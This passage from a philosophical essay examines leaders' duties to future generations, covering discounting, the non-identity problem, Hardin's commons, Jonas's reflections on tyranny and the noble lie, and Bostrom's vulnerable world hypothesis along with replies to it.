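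James Madison thought the principle went too far. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he replied in February 1790 that the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and that some debts, such as those taken on to repel a conquest, benefit the unborn. He considered it fair to pass on burdens as long as they didn't exceed the benefits that came with them. By this test, a government could leave its successors nuclear waste to guard if the reactors had also spared them something worse, but not if only its own generation gained.

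Jefferson's argument also applies to restrictions on technology. A permanent ban would bind people who had no say in it, and Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law does not solve this problem, because factions and bribery can block repeal. That is a reason to let restrictions lapse unless each generation renews them. Madison warned that laws with expiry dates would cause violent struggles over property each time they expired. Letting a restriction lapse might be far more dangerous when the technology could kill millions.

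### People who would not otherwise exist

Everyone grows from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had conceived a few months later would have had a different child. Public policies change where people live and work, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, and most of those people would probably not exist without the programme.

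The philosopher Derek Parfit saw that the idea of harming future people is hard to apply when a decision also affects who will be born. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. If American officials had banned leaded petrol in 1925, life would have differed in so many small ways that a particular child with lead poisoning in 1970 would almost certainly never have been born. Provided her life is worth living, the officials' decision to allow leaded petrol doesn't seem to have left her worse off, so it is hard to say whom they harmed. The problem arises only for decisions made before a person's conception, so a refiner whose lead poisoned her in 1970 harmed her in the ordinary sense.

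One reply redefines harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a threshold conception, on which an action can harm someone by causing her to live below a decent minimum, even if she would otherwise never have existed. The poisoned child can then complain that she is worse off than she ought to be. This definition is too narrow by itself, since a thief who takes a rich man's car harms him but leaves him well above the minimum. The encyclopedia solves this by counting an action as harmful if it meets either the threshold test or the ordinary one.

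Parfit thought that the identity of the people affected makes no difference to what we should do. In his example, a government can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition and treat the fetuses. The other would test women before conception and advise carriers to wait at least two months to conceive while they have treatment. Both would prevent the same handicap equally often, but testing in pregnancy helps particular children already conceived, while waiting leads to the birth of different children. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile, and many people agree.

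If he was right, a leader has reason to make future lives go better even without knowing whose lives they will be. But accepting his view means giving up the attractive idea that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. The threshold conception keeps that idea, but it can't explain why preventing future generations from existing would be wrong, because nobody would then live below the minimum.

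### Foresight and discounting

Leaders can't be blamed for failing to do the impossible, and nobody can forecast the needs of people in 2150 in detail. Thompson answers that we can still be confident those people won't want toxic chemicals or chronic disease. He adds that where we don't know what they will want, we have more reason to protect their ability to decide for themselves. Some forecasts are also more reliable over longer periods. It may be hard to tell whether a mine will be empty in ten years, but it is much easier to predict that it will be empty in a thousand.

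Leaders can also choose how much to find out, and they have a weaker excuse for being surprised if they shut down their own source of warnings. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, which produced 750 studies. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 study in which 91% of congressional staff found the office's reports useful or very useful, but Congress closed it in 1995.

Even a good forecast leaves open how much a distant loss should count today. Economists usually answer by *discounting*, which means dividing a future loss by (1 + *r*) once for every year until it happens, where *r* is the annual discount rate. A loss of 100 then counts as follows:

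| Years until the loss | At 0% | At 1% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 61 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 5 |
| 200 | 100 | 14 | 0.3 |

Two analysts could agree on every fact about a technology and still differ sevenfold on the present value of a loss a century from now, because one discounted it at 1% a year and the other at 3%.

Whether a discount rate is reasonable depends on why we are discounting. It makes sense to discount money because about £5 invested at 3% will grow to £100 in a century, and because an extra pound will matter less to people if they are richer by then. But neither reason shows that an injury in 2126 will hurt less than one today. A richer future does not excuse lasting damage either, since Thompson doubts that people would regard inherited knowledge as reasonable compensation for it.

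Discounting for uncertainty is less controversial. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that something unrelated, such as a cure, removes a danger for good. The danger then has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, so it makes sense to count a loss of 100 at that point as 37. We treat uncertain losses next week in the same way. John and MacAskill accept this as rational but note that better information can reduce the discount. Applying a single rate to everything is a problem, because some dangers fade while others become more likely over time.

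The serious dispute is over *pure time preference*, giving wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, one death today would count for more than 19 deaths a century from now, or 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. John and MacAskill want governments to set the rate at zero when assessing how laws affect future generations.

Defenders of a positive rate can argue that governments should respect citizens' preferences, and that most people care more about the near future. Thompson mentions a survey in which people gave less importance to saving lives in the future, but later studies weakened this evidence by finding that the wording of the questions explained at least some of the effect. Even if people do have this preference, wanting to enjoy their own money sooner doesn't give them authority over other people's lives.

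A more serious worry is that a zero discount rate could oblige living people to give up almost everything for their far more numerous successors. It would be more honest to answer that living people may keep a fair share for themselves than to pretend that a death in 500 years hardly matters.

### Is the duty distinctive to leaders?

None of these arguments gives political leaders a duty that nobody else has. All living citizens belong to Burke's partnership, and Rawls's principle applies to a whole generation. Thompson makes citizens trustees alongside their representatives, and the longtermist argument applies to anyone who can help. A scientist can refuse to develop a dangerous product, a firm can decline to sell it, and voters can support a party that would restrict it. On these arguments, leaders have the same kind of duty as everyone else, but theirs is larger because they have more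 power.

High office does add to the duty, though. Anyone on a beach who sees a swimmer in trouble should help if they can, but a lifeguard also has to watch the water. A chemist who learns that a fuel additive is poisonous should say so, but a health minister should have arranged for somebody to check. Leaders can also make rules that bind everyone, so only they can have a duty to use that power well. Jonas was right to single them out, but mainly because of what their office lets them do and what they agreed to when they took it.

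Sharing control doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. If a minister and a manufacturer could each have stopped a poisoning, neither is less responsible because the other also failed. But a leader's responsibility does depend on what other people will let him do. A president who asked for a ban on leaded petrol, explained the evidence and lost the vote would have done most of what his office required, and the legislators and voters who rejected the ban would bear much of the responsibility for what followed.

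## Why did some thinkers conclude that democracy could not impose restraint?

A president who asks for a ban on a dangerous product and loses the vote may have done their duty, but the product stays on sale. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, several writers came to expect democracies to reject such restraints nearly every time. They worried mainly about population growth, pollution and dwindling resources, and they thought the necessary sacrifices were too large for people to accept freely. The oil crisis that began in 1973 made such fears respectable. In *Laudatio*, a speech in honour of Jonas, the German philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) called the crisis the most important event in the intellectual history of the post-war period, because utopias three centuries old began to collapse then.

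### Hardin's pasture

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of the argument. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* traces the example to the economist William Forster Lloyd in 1833.

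Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, spread equally among all ten. The owner loses only 0.2 from the damage and gains 0.8 overall, so he adds the cow. If all ten reason this way, each gains 1 and loses 2, leaving them all worse off.

Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who held back would lose out to people who didn't. In the case of family size, which worried him most, those who held back would also leave fewer descendants. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Governments don't try to prevent bank robbery by asking robbers to be responsible, and Hardin wanted them to use coercion to protect other shared resources too, through taxes and penalties as well as prohibitions.

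This proposal is democratic, since all ten herders have a reason to vote for it. A fine of 1 unit per extra cow would make adding one unprofitable, and without it each herder would lose 1. They accept restraint as long as it binds their neighbours too.

The agreement breaks down if the damage comes late. If the pasture fails only after all ten herders have died, each gains 1 from an extra cow and loses nothing, so selfish herders would unanimously reject the fine. Hardin's remedy therefore deals with an ordinary collective-action problem, but it protects future generations only if enough voters already care about them.

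Restraint among the living doesn't always need a government to order it, either. *Tragedy of the Commons*, a later article by Hardin, describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch full of grass, surrounded by devastated land. The owners had split the ranch into five sections and grazed one each year, giving each section four years to recover.

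Private ownership works less well for pollution. In 1968 Hardin noted that a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream often can't see why he shouldn't muddy the water. Some communities have limited the use of shared resources without either private owners or a distant ruler. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made this case famous in *Governing the Commons* (1990). But the villagers knew one another and could count each other's cows. Refiners on several continents are harder to monitor, and the people they harm may live a century later.

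### From agreement to obedience

The economist Robert Heilbroner went further than Hardin in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974). He feared population growth, the spread of nuclear weapons to desperate countries, and the environmental damage from industry. He thought both capitalist and socialist governments relied on economic growth to keep the peace, because it is easier to share out a growing income than a fixed one. Once growth had to stop, he expected struggles over income that democracies might not survive. He concluded, with obvious distaste, that humanity might get through these dangers only under governments that could command far more obedience than a democracy can. He also thought people would probably accept such governments, because a long childhood leaves everyone with some readiness to obey.

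William Ophuls, a political scientist, was more interested in competence than in obedience. In *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), he argued that American liberty had depended on an unusual abundance, first of land and then of fossil fuel, and that scarcity would bring back the need for strong government. He borrowed Plato's comparison of the state to a ship, arguing that the more dangerous the voyage, the more sense it makes for passengers to leave the steering to a skilled pilot. He expected power to pass to people with ecological expertise, a form of *guardianship*, or rule by those thought to have superior knowledge or virtue. He hoped that a few firm limits set from above would still leave people free in their daily lives.

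The comparison with a ship is persuasive on technical questions, but much of the politics of scarcity concerns what people want and who should go without. A navigator knows where the rocks are, and it would be foolish to put their position to a vote. But his training doesn't tell him where the passengers want to go or which of them should give up their food if supplies run short.

Hardin, Heilbroner and Ophuls all believed that the danger was real and fairly close, that no invention would remove it in time, and that people would not restrain themselves individually. Hardin thought it was enough for a majority to agree to limits that bound everyone. Heilbroner doubted that majorities would accept enough restraint, and Ophuls doubted that majorities were competent to choose. Hardin later moved closer to the other two, and by 1978 he was writing that a crowded world needed something like Thomas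 Hobbes's Leviathan, an all-powerful sovereign who keeps the peace by force.

### Jonas compares capitalism and communism

Jonas took up the same problem in the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility*. His argument there depends on the assumption, quoted by Dinneen, that humanity lives in an "apocalyptic situation" and faces universal catastrophe if things continue as they are. He mainly had in mind a gradual catastrophe caused by growing production, consumption and population, rather than nuclear war, which he thought plain fear could largely prevent. Since rich societies would have to consume less, he asked whether liberal capitalism or Marxism was better able to make them do it.

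Jonas thought Marxism had several advantages on paper. It promoted a frugality "alien to capitalist society", and it had persuaded people to make sacrifices with enthusiasm. An essay on markets and morality published by Via Regia adds that individual and collective interests are supposed to be the same under socialism, so in theory nobody gains by polluting. Jonas thought the liberal state protects people's safety and rights but requires little of them in return. He wanted Marxism to keep its discipline but drop one of its central parts, the promise of a future utopia of plenty.

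A ruler who did not need anyone's consent could also impose unpopular measures quickly. Jonas therefore considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". Dinneen, who defends him, asks whether such a tyranny has ever existed.

Jonas then looked at how communist states actually behaved and found these advantages smaller. State factories had no shareholders, but their managers still had reason to maximise output. Communist countries could be as selfish towards one another as capitalist ones. Marxists also tended to revere technology, which made them unlikely to restrain it.

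### The noble lie and the grim truth

Even a tyrant needs some cooperation, and Jonas doubted that comfortable people would willingly give up their way of life for future generations or poorer countries. He therefore considered the "noble lie" of Plato's *Republic*, in which rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that everyone will accept their place. Jonas called such mass deception a "dangerous game", but thought it might eventually be the only political option left.

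Jonas imagined leaders who would act from fear while appearing to act from hope. They might keep the ideal of utopia alive because it inspires people, although they knew it was false. Where they couldn't share burdens equally, they would make it look as if they had. He also imagined a "new Machiavelli" who would have to teach these methods in secret.

Dinneen reports Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that the scheme contradicts itself, since it forces responsibility on people when responsibility ought to come from freedom. It would also be hard to run. People who believe their sacrifices will bring abundance will want to know when it is coming, and officials who have lied about a policy's purpose can't easily ask the public whether it is working.

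Jonas himself wondered whether the noble lie underestimated people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire", he wrote. He thought it might eventually inspire the many as well as the few, and called this the better hope in dark times. If he was right, the argument for deceiving people fails, and so does much of the argument for tyranny, because the truth could persuade voters to accept restraint.

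### Was it a recommendation or a warning?

Richard Wolin, a historian of ideas, complained that readers had entirely neglected these chapters of Jonas's work. Dinneen reports that Wolin pointed to Jonas's suggestion that a tyranny, if a benign one, might be necessary to curb people's destructive habits. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside argued that Jonas's premises lead to authoritarianism, because if most people find the natural sciences hard to understand and don't want to limit themselves, those who do understand must decide. He added that Jonas had compared real democracies with an idealised communism.

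Jokubaitis (2021) is harsher in *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization*, reading Jonas as defending a government that controls every aspect of life. He points out that such a government could destroy the "genuine" human life that Jonas's imperative is supposed to protect. Jonas himself fled Nazi Germany, and Chernilo finds these tendencies hard to reconcile with what Jonas wrote about Jews losing their civil freedoms there.

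Dinneen reads the same passages as an application of Jonas's heuristics of fear. On this view, Jonas described tyranny to frighten his readers into cutting their consumption while they still had a choice. Dinneen's best evidence is Jonas's remark that the solution lies in restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". Dinneen also answers Whiteside by pointing to the pages on real communist states. One could add that a man planning to deceive the public would be unlikely to announce it in a published book.

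In his 1987 speech accepting the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, Jonas complained that people had taken his remarks about a threatening "spectre of tyranny" as a recommendation when he had meant them as a warning. He said that extreme situations leave no room for democracy's slow procedures, so we must prevent such situations from arising.

Jonas returned to the subject in the last year of his life, in an interview after the 1992 Rio conference on the environment (Jonas 1994, *Responsabilidad y perplejidad*). When the interviewer suggested that he had brought communism's advantages to light, he replied that he had only weighed them. But he admitted that he had thought a planned economy better placed in some respects, because it could hold down people's consumption. He was very surprised that pollution was much worse in the communist East than in the capitalist West, and said he still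 didn't understand why the attempt had failed so badly.

None of this made him confident about democracy. He said voters would always care more about their jobs and income in the next few years than about the future of the planet. When asked what would be better, he had no idea, and he thought an honest philosopher should admit to being perplexed.

Dinneen seems right that Jonas meant the book as a warning. Its tone fits that reading, and Jonas's later account supports it, although he gave that account eight years afterwards and had a reputation to defend. But this reading defends Jonas less than it appears to, because "Act now, or you will need a tyrant" frightens people only if a tyrant really could do what a democracy could not. Jonas believed that, at least for emergencies. So Wolin and Whiteside are also right that he accepted compulsion as a last resort, and his claim about what a tyrant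 could do needs testing on either reading.

### From stubborn voters to a wise ruler

Heilbroner, Ophuls and, in his more pessimistic passages, Jonas argued that because voters resist sacrifice, a ruler who didn't depend on them would impose the right sacrifice. This conclusion doesn't follow unless several other things are true.

The ruler would have to know which sacrifice was right. Spaemann correctly said that the conditions of human survival are not subject to a vote, but he added that nobody has privileged knowledge of them. Jonas himself considered all the quantitative predictions of ecology uncertain.

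Hardin's essay illustrates the danger. In 1968 he considered the freedom to have as many children as one likes intolerable, and a well-informed tyrant of the time might well have agreed. Since then, the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to under two and a half, and many countries saw a decline without forcing people to have fewer children.

The ruler would also have to want the right sacrifice. If voters care too little about the future, the ruler would have to care unusually strongly about it. Even without elections, a dictator needs the support of generals, party officials and the police. These people want cars and large houses as much as voters do, and they won't live to see 2150 either.

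Even a ruler with the right aims depends on subordinates to carry out orders and report honestly. An official who might lose his job for missing a pollution target has a reason to falsify the figures, and in a country without a free press he is more likely to get away with it. The policy must also outlast the ruler. Protecting people for a century would take perhaps five or six good rulers in a row, and a tyranny has no reliable way to choose good successors.

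Suppose a strong ruler must know the right sacrifice, want to impose it, carry it out honestly, and be followed by good successors. If each condition is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all four is about 24%. That is still better than a democracy certain to fail, but the case for a strong ruler depends on a very low estimate of what democracies can do. Voters' dislike of sacrifice doesn't justify such an estimate by itself.

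Voters may resist restraint for different reasons, and only some of those reasons support the argument that democracy cannot impose it. Someone who refuses to give up a car because the neighbours are keeping theirs faces the problem Hardin described, and a law that binds everyone would solve it. Someone who thinks the burden is unfair may be right. Chernilo asks how Jonas would decide what counts as a tolerable sacrifice, particularly for people too poor to lead a decent life now. A ruler who doesn't need votes can impose the sacrifice on the people least able to object.

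India tried something close to this during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and her government pursued population control with quotas and threats. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them poor men under heavy pressure. Voters removed her from office in March 1977. One case can't show that every such ruler would behave this way, but it shows how easily a sacrifice that a ruler considers right can fall on the weak.

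The argument is strongest against the remaining voters, who understand the danger and would share the burden fairly but still prefer their own comfort to the lives of people in 2150. Even then, it holds only if nothing short of tyranny would work, and by 1987 Jonas had a milder suggestion. In his speech, he passed on an idea from constitutional experts that a democracy could remove technologies with possibly irreversible effects from market control. These technologies would be forbidden until special legislation expressly allowed them, and the constitution could require long moratoria and more than a simple majority.

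Voters might accept such a rule more easily than austerity, because it asks them to forgo things they don't yet have. Tetraethyl lead, for example, would have been much easier to stop before its first sale in 1923 than after motorists had got used to it and refiners had invested in it. But a minority could also use the rule to block a useful technology, including one that would make people safer.

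Jonas admitted that it would do nothing about harms already under way. Dealing with those would require everyone to live differently, and he did not know how a government could bring that about without causing mass unemployment, which would frighten people more than the distant danger. He left that problem to the economists. His remaining hope was that smaller disasters would frighten people in time, and he thought that Chernobyl and the dying forests had already done more than any amount of preaching.

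## Would a dangerous enough discovery require global policing and government?

If a single discovery can endanger civilisation within days, smaller disasters will not frighten people into restraint in time, as Jonas hoped they would. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) concluded that surviving such a discovery would, in the worst cases, require far more policing within countries and far more global government than the world has ever had.

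In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

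Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that people could instead have made one with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If a government had closed every physics department, thousands of expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government might have confiscated all the glass it could find, but pieces would have remained everywhere.

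### The hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (nearly 1.2 billion people in 2019), a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he thought a disaster on this scale could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

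Nick Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and gives it three features. First, states have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*. They can't monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for *global governance*, because no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake. Finally, people have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

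Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Societies survive this because a murderer can usually kill only a few people. The hypothesis concerns what would happen if that changed.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

In a *type-1* vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. One example is the glass-and-battery bomb, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes". No single bomber could end civilisation, but hundreds acting separately might each destroy a city. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if each attack does more damage. If a crude bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort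 could produce a germ that killed billions after one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have each sought both nuclear and biological weapons.

In a *type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear missiles that would survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither side could safely strike first. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" scenario, in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first would then suffer fairly little damage, and fear of the other side could be enough to start a war that neither wanted.

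*Type-2b* covers damage caused by very many people, each contributing a little for ordinary reasons. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so everyday driving and heating raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Hardin's pasture and leaded petrol are examples of the same structure, with much less at stake.

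A *type-0* vulnerability is a technology's hidden risk of causing a catastrophe by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists predicted that Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier calculation had contained a comparable mistake, the 1945 test would have ended human history.

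Bostrom reserves type 0 for bad luck, where the inventors would have gone ahead even if everyone had been cooperating. Suppose the scientists had known that the atomic bomb had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten years of study would settle the question. They might have tested it anyway for fear that Hitler would build one first. That would be a type-2a case, because rivalry, not ignorance, would be the cause. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity would forbid the test, but a leader who obeyed the ban would have to trust his enemies to obey it too.

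### Slowing inventions and changing motives

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two would help only a little.

Stopping all technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

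A more selective policy is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, it would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, on the grounds that slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for easier bombs. It would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The policy can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because it matters whether a vaccine is ready before the germ is created. Delaying a dangerous discovery can also be worthwhile even if somebody else would make it anyway, because a month's delay can mean one less month of danger before a defence is ready. But some weapons may always be easier to use than to stop, and delay would only postpone the danger from those.

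Changing people's motives would do little to protect against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to carry out such attacks, would cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 willing attackers and the number needed is between 1 and 1,000, which spans three tenfold ranges. Cutting the attackers to 500 prevents an attack only if more than 500 are needed. Those cases make up about 0.3 of one range, so the cut removes about 10% of the risk. With a million attackers and six ranges, halving the number removes about 5%.

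Changing motives is more promising when only a few states matter. If two nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, a safe first strike would tempt neither of them. When millions of people do the damage, the outcome depends on how much money they would give up to avoid it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world to take part. If people became twice as altruistic, it might take a saving of 2% to tempt them, but this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving were between 1% and 2%.

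Other precautions can also fail. Other scientists can rediscover a secret, governments can't restrict materials that are already in every home, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

### Policing, government or both

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Which of them the world would need depends on who does the damage.

| Vulnerability | Who does the damage | What would be needed |
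|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | Individuals and small groups | Preventive policing everywhere, plus global governance if any state refuses to provide it |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | A few powerful states | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Very many ordinary people | Global governance; intensive policing only if the acts are hard to observe |
| Hidden accident (type 0) | Well-meaning inventors | Better risk assessment, then enough coordination to make everyone hold off |

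Policing against easy nukes would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the apocalyptic residual and would not be deterred by any punishment. One in a million was about 7,700 people in 2019. If each of them made one attempt, police who stopped 99.9% of attempts would still miss about eight. If a single success would end civilisation, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 73,000 to give civilisation a 90% chance of survival.

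Emissions are much easier to police than a dangerous discovery. They build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape punishment. The hard part is getting every state to make and enforce the rules, and an effective world institution could compel them to.

Domestic policing doesn't stop a government from attacking its neighbours, and it may make war worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. A global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. The failed American plan of 1946 would have done roughly the same for atomic energy.

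A germ that could kill billions would require both global policing and global government. If one country refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy, an attacker could work there and endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country, however well run in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Under this argument, even a democracy would lose the right to decide how much privacy its citizens have.

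### The freedom tag

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones constantly upload encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

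Bostrom writes that monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year. For 7.7 billion people, that is about US$1.08 trillion a year. The claim is true only if world GDP per person is above US$14,000, which depends on how GDP is measured, and Bostrom doesn't specify a measure.

World GDP per person in 2019 was roughly US$11,300 at market exchange rates, so the tags would have cost about 1.2% of world GDP. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, GDP per person was roughly US$17,000 and the tags would have cost about 0.8%. The claim is true at purchasing power parity but was false at market exchange rates, which are arguably the better measure for cameras and chips because countries buy them at world prices. The US$140 figure is a supposition about future costs, not an estimate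 of what the system would cost today.

Governments couldn't safely wait for the danger to appear before building a global policing system. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anyone could use it to commit mass murder. The police would have days or hours to respond, but the system would take years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to design it to work only with permission from several independent bodies.

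### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom says he does not judge whether the arguments for measures such as the freedom tag outweigh the arguments against them, though readers often take the tag for a recommendation. He says he has written almost nothing about the disadvantages because people already know them well. He claims to have found one considerable reason in favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The misreading is partly his own fault. He writes in the policy summary at the start of his paper that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a hurried reader could easily stop there.

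He acknowledges some of the dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which could mean permanent dictatorship.

The argument supports only narrow powers. Within a country, it supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority very strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague, but gives no reason to watch for tax evasion or dissent. Between countries, it supports the power to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, but not lesser disputes such as those over fishing quotas. Governments could still use these powers more widely than the argument justifies, because cameras that can spot a bomb-maker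 can also spot a protester.

The argument also does not require the power to be legitimate. Bostrom accepts that one superpower could satisfy the hypothesis if it were dominant enough to impose its safeguards on everyone else in an emergency. This is probably the most troubling part of the paper. A lack of legitimacy would also be a practical problem, because the system would need cooperation in every country.

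### How likely is a black ball?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of the paper. Many people in technology were then warning that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs and computers, but Hanson had never seen a data series that showed such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The deadliest weapons had become far more powerful up to the hydrogen bomb, but they needed large support teams, and a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle.

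This is good evidence against a danger that grows steadily, but weaker evidence against a sudden one. In 1933, Szilard could not have used a graph of past weapons to work out whether a bomb would need enriched uranium or something as common as a sheet of glass.

A long run of safe inventions also doesn't show that future inventions will be safe. Suppose people have made 100 million inventions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being a black ball. They would have had about a 90% chance of avoiding one so far, but would have about a 63% chance of drawing at least one in the next billion inventions. These figures are made up and assume that every invention is equally risky, so they show only that humanity's record so far is consistent with both a safe world and a vulnerable one.

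Hanson also objects to Bostrom's choice of what to study. He argues that if Bostrom looks for new and extreme reasons to want more government, somebody should look equally hard for such reasons to want less. This seems right, because the reasons on both sides have to be weighed against each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable, and that worldwide policing would prevent devastation in 80% of those cases, lowering the risk by 8 percentage points. If the same system brought a 10% chance of permanent dictatorship, and we thought that equally bad, the world would be better off without it. If the chance of vulnerability were 30%, the reduction would be 24 points and the system would be worth having. Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate the chance of vulnerability or of permanent dictatorship.

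### Could the remedy increase the danger?

Worldwide policing might also produce more people who want to destroy the world. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of such people, the "apocalyptic residual". He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, embitters more people, and so requires more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

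A novel can illustrate this effect but can't show how common it is, and the evidence from real cases is mixed. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, and some writers think this hardened him. But Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, developed in a democracy.

The size of the effect may also matter less than Ćirković supposes. If halving the number of willing attackers removes only 5% or 10% of the risk, then doubling that number adds only about as much. Deradicalisation would then also help only modestly, though it would still be worth doing and wouldn't threaten anyone's liberty. Ćirković doesn't expect deradicalisation to eliminate willing attackers, and he grants that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

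A greater danger is that the people who run the system misuse it. Bostrom concedes in a note that either remedy could make civilisation more vulnerable overall, for example if leaders with such powers took more foolish risks. Leaders with the power to prevent a disaster might also not want to use it. Bostrom suggests that a world government could keep its own nuclear arsenal, but it might then threaten rebels with those weapons. His best reply is that governments might otherwise build a surveillance system in a panic during a crisis, without safeguards, and that building one carefully in calmer times could prevent this. That is possible, but governments could also expand the careful system in a panic.

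### Could defences keep up?

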